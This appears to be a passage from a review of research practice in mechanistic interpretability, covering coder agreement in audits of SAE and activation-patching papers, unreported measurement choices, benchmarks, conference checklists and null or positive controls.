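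The coders agreed much less about other questions. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. On how much a paper disclosed about its assumptions, the coders agreed 57% of the time. The published figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 42%, so

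κ = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.26

| Question | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| What kind of claim does the abstract make? | 80% | 0.56 |
| Does the paper disclose its assumptions? | 57% | 0.26 |
| Does it include a falsifiability test? | 77% | 0.52 |
| Does it offer a validation metric as causal support? | 77% | 0.43 |

The coders disagreed about whether informal remarks on limitations count as partial disclosure. Lin and Liu argue that this disagreement strengthens their case, because clearly labelled assumptions would be easier to recognise. They may be right, but the coders were also guessing about text they hadn't seen.

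Further checks produced a similar range. One of the paper's authors recoded 20 of the abstracts and judged that 16 presented a validation metric as support for a causal claim, but agreed with the lenient codes on only 13 of the 20. Another coder recoded all 30, and agreement with the lenient codes for disclosure was barely above chance (kappa = 0.08).

The difference between SAE and activation patching papers might suggest that criticism changes practice. Under the lenient rule, all six SAE papers offered a validation metric as causal support, but only two of the seven activation patching papers did. Lin and Liu attribute the lower figure partly to research on misleading patches, such as Makelov and colleagues' study. Another explanation is that some of the seven papers are themselves critiques. In the audit of ten, the only two papers that clearly separated validation from identification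 were about flaws in existing methods. Testing whether the critiques influenced anyone else would require comparing other patching papers published before and after them.

### Where five papers measured an effect

An audit is more informative when it also shows how much an unreported choice matters. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) examines a common test of an SAE feature, in which researchers switch the feature off and measure how much the model's next-word probabilities change. To switch off a feature with direction d and activity a at some word, they replace the activation h with h − ad.

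A feature is usually active at many words, so researchers have to pick one at which to measure it. They normally pick the word where the feature is most active, but that word depends on the SAE, so researchers comparing two SAEs may be measuring the same feature at different words.

Noël first checked this on six SAEs that Google had released for Gemma 2 2B. The study matched similar features across each pair of SAEs, and the two SAEs gave the same word for only 30% to 48% of the matched features. Among near-duplicate features, the figure reached about 60%.

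To find out how much this affected results, Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting values, changing one setting each time, so that a feature could be followed from one SAE to the next. In Gemma 2 2B, two SAEs picked the same word for a feature 13.9% of the time, compared with 3.5% if they had chosen at random among the words where it was active. Noël then calculated how much of the variation in measured effects came from SAEs disagreeing about particular features:

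| Model | Each SAE picks its own words | All SAEs use the same words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 11.9% | 2.4% |

Measuring at the same words removed most of the disagreement. That disagreement was a modest part of the total variation, but it is the part that matters when researchers compare SAEs. For the smaller model, the result also depended on the rule for choosing the shared words, and a second rule left 6.3% instead of 2.4%. More text didn't help because it added more words on which the SAEs differed.

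The problem had affected an earlier version of the study. A feature's causal importance changed so much between SAEs that Noël concluded it isn't really a property of the feature. Noël withdrew that conclusion after measuring every SAE at the same words.

Another unreported choice reversed a result. Switching off a very active feature changes the activations more than switching off a weak one, so researchers can either report the raw effect or divide it by the size of that change. Noël compared the rarest features of a trained SAE with features from a random one. The trained features had 0.68 times the effect of the random features before the division and 1.69 times after it, and neither confidence interval included 1.

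Noël then checked what five published papers, one from 2023, three from 2024 and one from 2026, say about these choices. Noël found none that divides the effect by the size of the change, although one uses a measure for which the question doesn't arise in the same way. Noël concludes that none of the five reports where it measured, but according to Noël's own table, Anthropic's 2024 paper used a single hand-picked word.

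The audit covers only what the papers report. Noël expects that some of the researchers took precautions they didn't mention, and admits using the usual convention in an earlier draft without reporting it. The 2026 paper reports neither choice, which is no sign of improvement, but one paper can't show a trend. The experiments also cover only two models from the same family.

### Benchmarks and checklists

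Without a proper before-and-after count, the remaining evidence is indirect. One possible sign of change is researchers' use of shared benchmarks, as in the 2025 competition based on MIB. Mueller and colleagues say the benchmark increases their confidence that the field has made real progress, but that progress concerns how well methods score and doesn't show how many researchers outside the competition use the benchmark.

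Citation counts are a poor measure of how many researchers use a benchmark. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a paper about automated scores for explanations, cites SAEBench, but a citation alone doesn't show that researchers ran the benchmark. Chanin ran it extensively and advised people to stop using two of its measures, and a citation count would include this criticism as support. A more useful survey would cover every new SAE design published in a given year and record whether the paper reports SAEBench scores and whether it still relies on the two measures that failed.

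Conference checklists are another possible sign of change. NeurIPS asks authors whether they report error bars or other suitable information about statistical significance, and tells them to explain what variation the error bars capture. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) states in its checklist that its experiments used three random seeds and that it reports the mean and standard deviation.

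This is better than a single run, but it is self-reported, and three runs are too few to estimate variability well. If the results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. Repeating the training also doesn't show what would happen with different data or another model.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, repeated an analysis more thoroughly, looking for attention heads that focus on the previous word in nine separately trained copies of each of four Pythia models. These heads appeared at a similar stage of training in every copy, but their position in the network varied more. A paper with three SAE seeds and a paper with nine trained models could both get a "yes" on the checklist question, so counting the answers would not show this difference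 in thoroughness.

It isn't clear that checklists change what researchers do, either. Coakley and colleagues compared how quickly seven kinds of documentation were improving before and after each of the five conferences introduced a checklist or similar guideline. Improvement sped up in only 15 of the 35 cases, no more than expected by chance. The exception was reporting of the computer hardware used, which improved faster at every conference. At NeurIPS, its rate of increase went from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year.

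This doesn't prove that checklists fail, because some practices were already so common that they had little room to improve, and ICML had only two years of data after its checklist began. A specific question about hardware may also be easier to act on than a general one about significance. If so, asking "Did you run the method on a network with random weights?" might work better than asking whether the evaluation was adequate.

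Workshop calls for negative results are even weaker evidence, because they show what the organisers want without showing how many researchers submit negative results or how many of those papers the workshops accept. A count of conference papers would also miss Google DeepMind's influential negative results on SAEs, which came out as a forum post.

### Who is adopting the reforms?

Some recent papers follow the reformers' advice. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to look for changes in a model after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers. It then repeated the analysis with a random SAE of the same size, citing *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* as the reason. The random SAE detected the change too, so the paper concludes that its result isn't evidence about trained SAE features and avoids calling it an "SAE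 signature".

Comparison with a null model changed what this paper claimed. One random SAE was enough to test whether detection required a trained one. However, the paper repeats the earlier study's overstated claim that random baselines match trained SAEs.

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared the effect of ablating chosen attention heads with the effect of ablating 1,000 random selections of heads, and another 1,000 matched by layer. It repeated the procedure on a second model and reported a p-value of 0.001, about the smallest possible with 1,000 random selections.

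*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) adds a positive control, a case where the method ought to find something. For each SAE feature tested, the researchers ablated a direction chosen for its influence on the model's score for a concept word. If the method couldn't detect this direction, its failure to detect the feature would mean little. The method detected the chosen direction 79% of the time in one layer of a small Pythia model and every time in another layer.

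In one layer of a larger model, however, ablating the direction harmed predictions of the concept less than other predictions in 93% of cases. The control had failed there, so the researchers didn't use it for that model. They also chose their main outcome in advance and separately reported an unplanned measure.

As their titles suggest, all three papers are partly about how to test interpretability claims, so their careful controls aren't surprising. The same is true of most of the pre-registered studies. There are still few of these, and nobody appears to have counted them systematically.

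A count that mixed papers about a practice with papers that only use it could be misleading. Suppose 5 of 100 papers used a null model in 2023 and 20 of 100 did in 2026, but 15 of those 20 were about null models. Only 5 of the other 85 papers used one, so ordinary practice would have barely changed. A fair count would separate out the papers that set out to explain a behaviour or introduce a method.

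There is little evidence on that larger group. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, reports that many papers still lack adequate baselines and that different methods still use incompatible metrics. It gives no count to support this, and it proposes its own new evaluation framework. Bai and colleagues counted how many human-written code repositories adequately reported uncertainty or significance, but they examined only ten and have no earlier sample for comparison.

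### Three papers from Anthropic

Comparing papers from one laboratory removes some of the differences between research groups. Both audits covered Anthropic's 2023 paper on SAEs in a small language model and its 2024 paper on Claude 3 Sonnet:

| Practice | 2023 paper | 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| States identification assumptions | No | No |
| Includes a falsifiability test | No | No |
| Offers a validation metric as causal support | Yes | Yes |
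| Reports where it measured a feature's effect | No | One hand-picked word |
| Divides the effect by the size of the change | Not reported | Not reported |

The first three rows come from Lin and Liu, and the last two come from Noël. The papers differ on only one practice, and both appeared before most of the proposals.

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers working on natural language autoencoders warned that a description might go beyond what the activation contains. That warning would probably count as partial disclosure under Lin and Liu's rules, which would be more than either earlier paper got. The comparison is limited, however, because this risk is easier to notice than the assumptions behind an SAE feature.

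This is only an illustration, and three papers couldn't show that a laboratory had changed its standards even if someone had coded them all in the same way. A fuller comparison would also cover null models, uncertainty, baselines and released code. Released code would need careful interpretation. Outsiders couldn't repeat the 2024 experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet even with all the code, because Anthropic hasn't published the model's weights.
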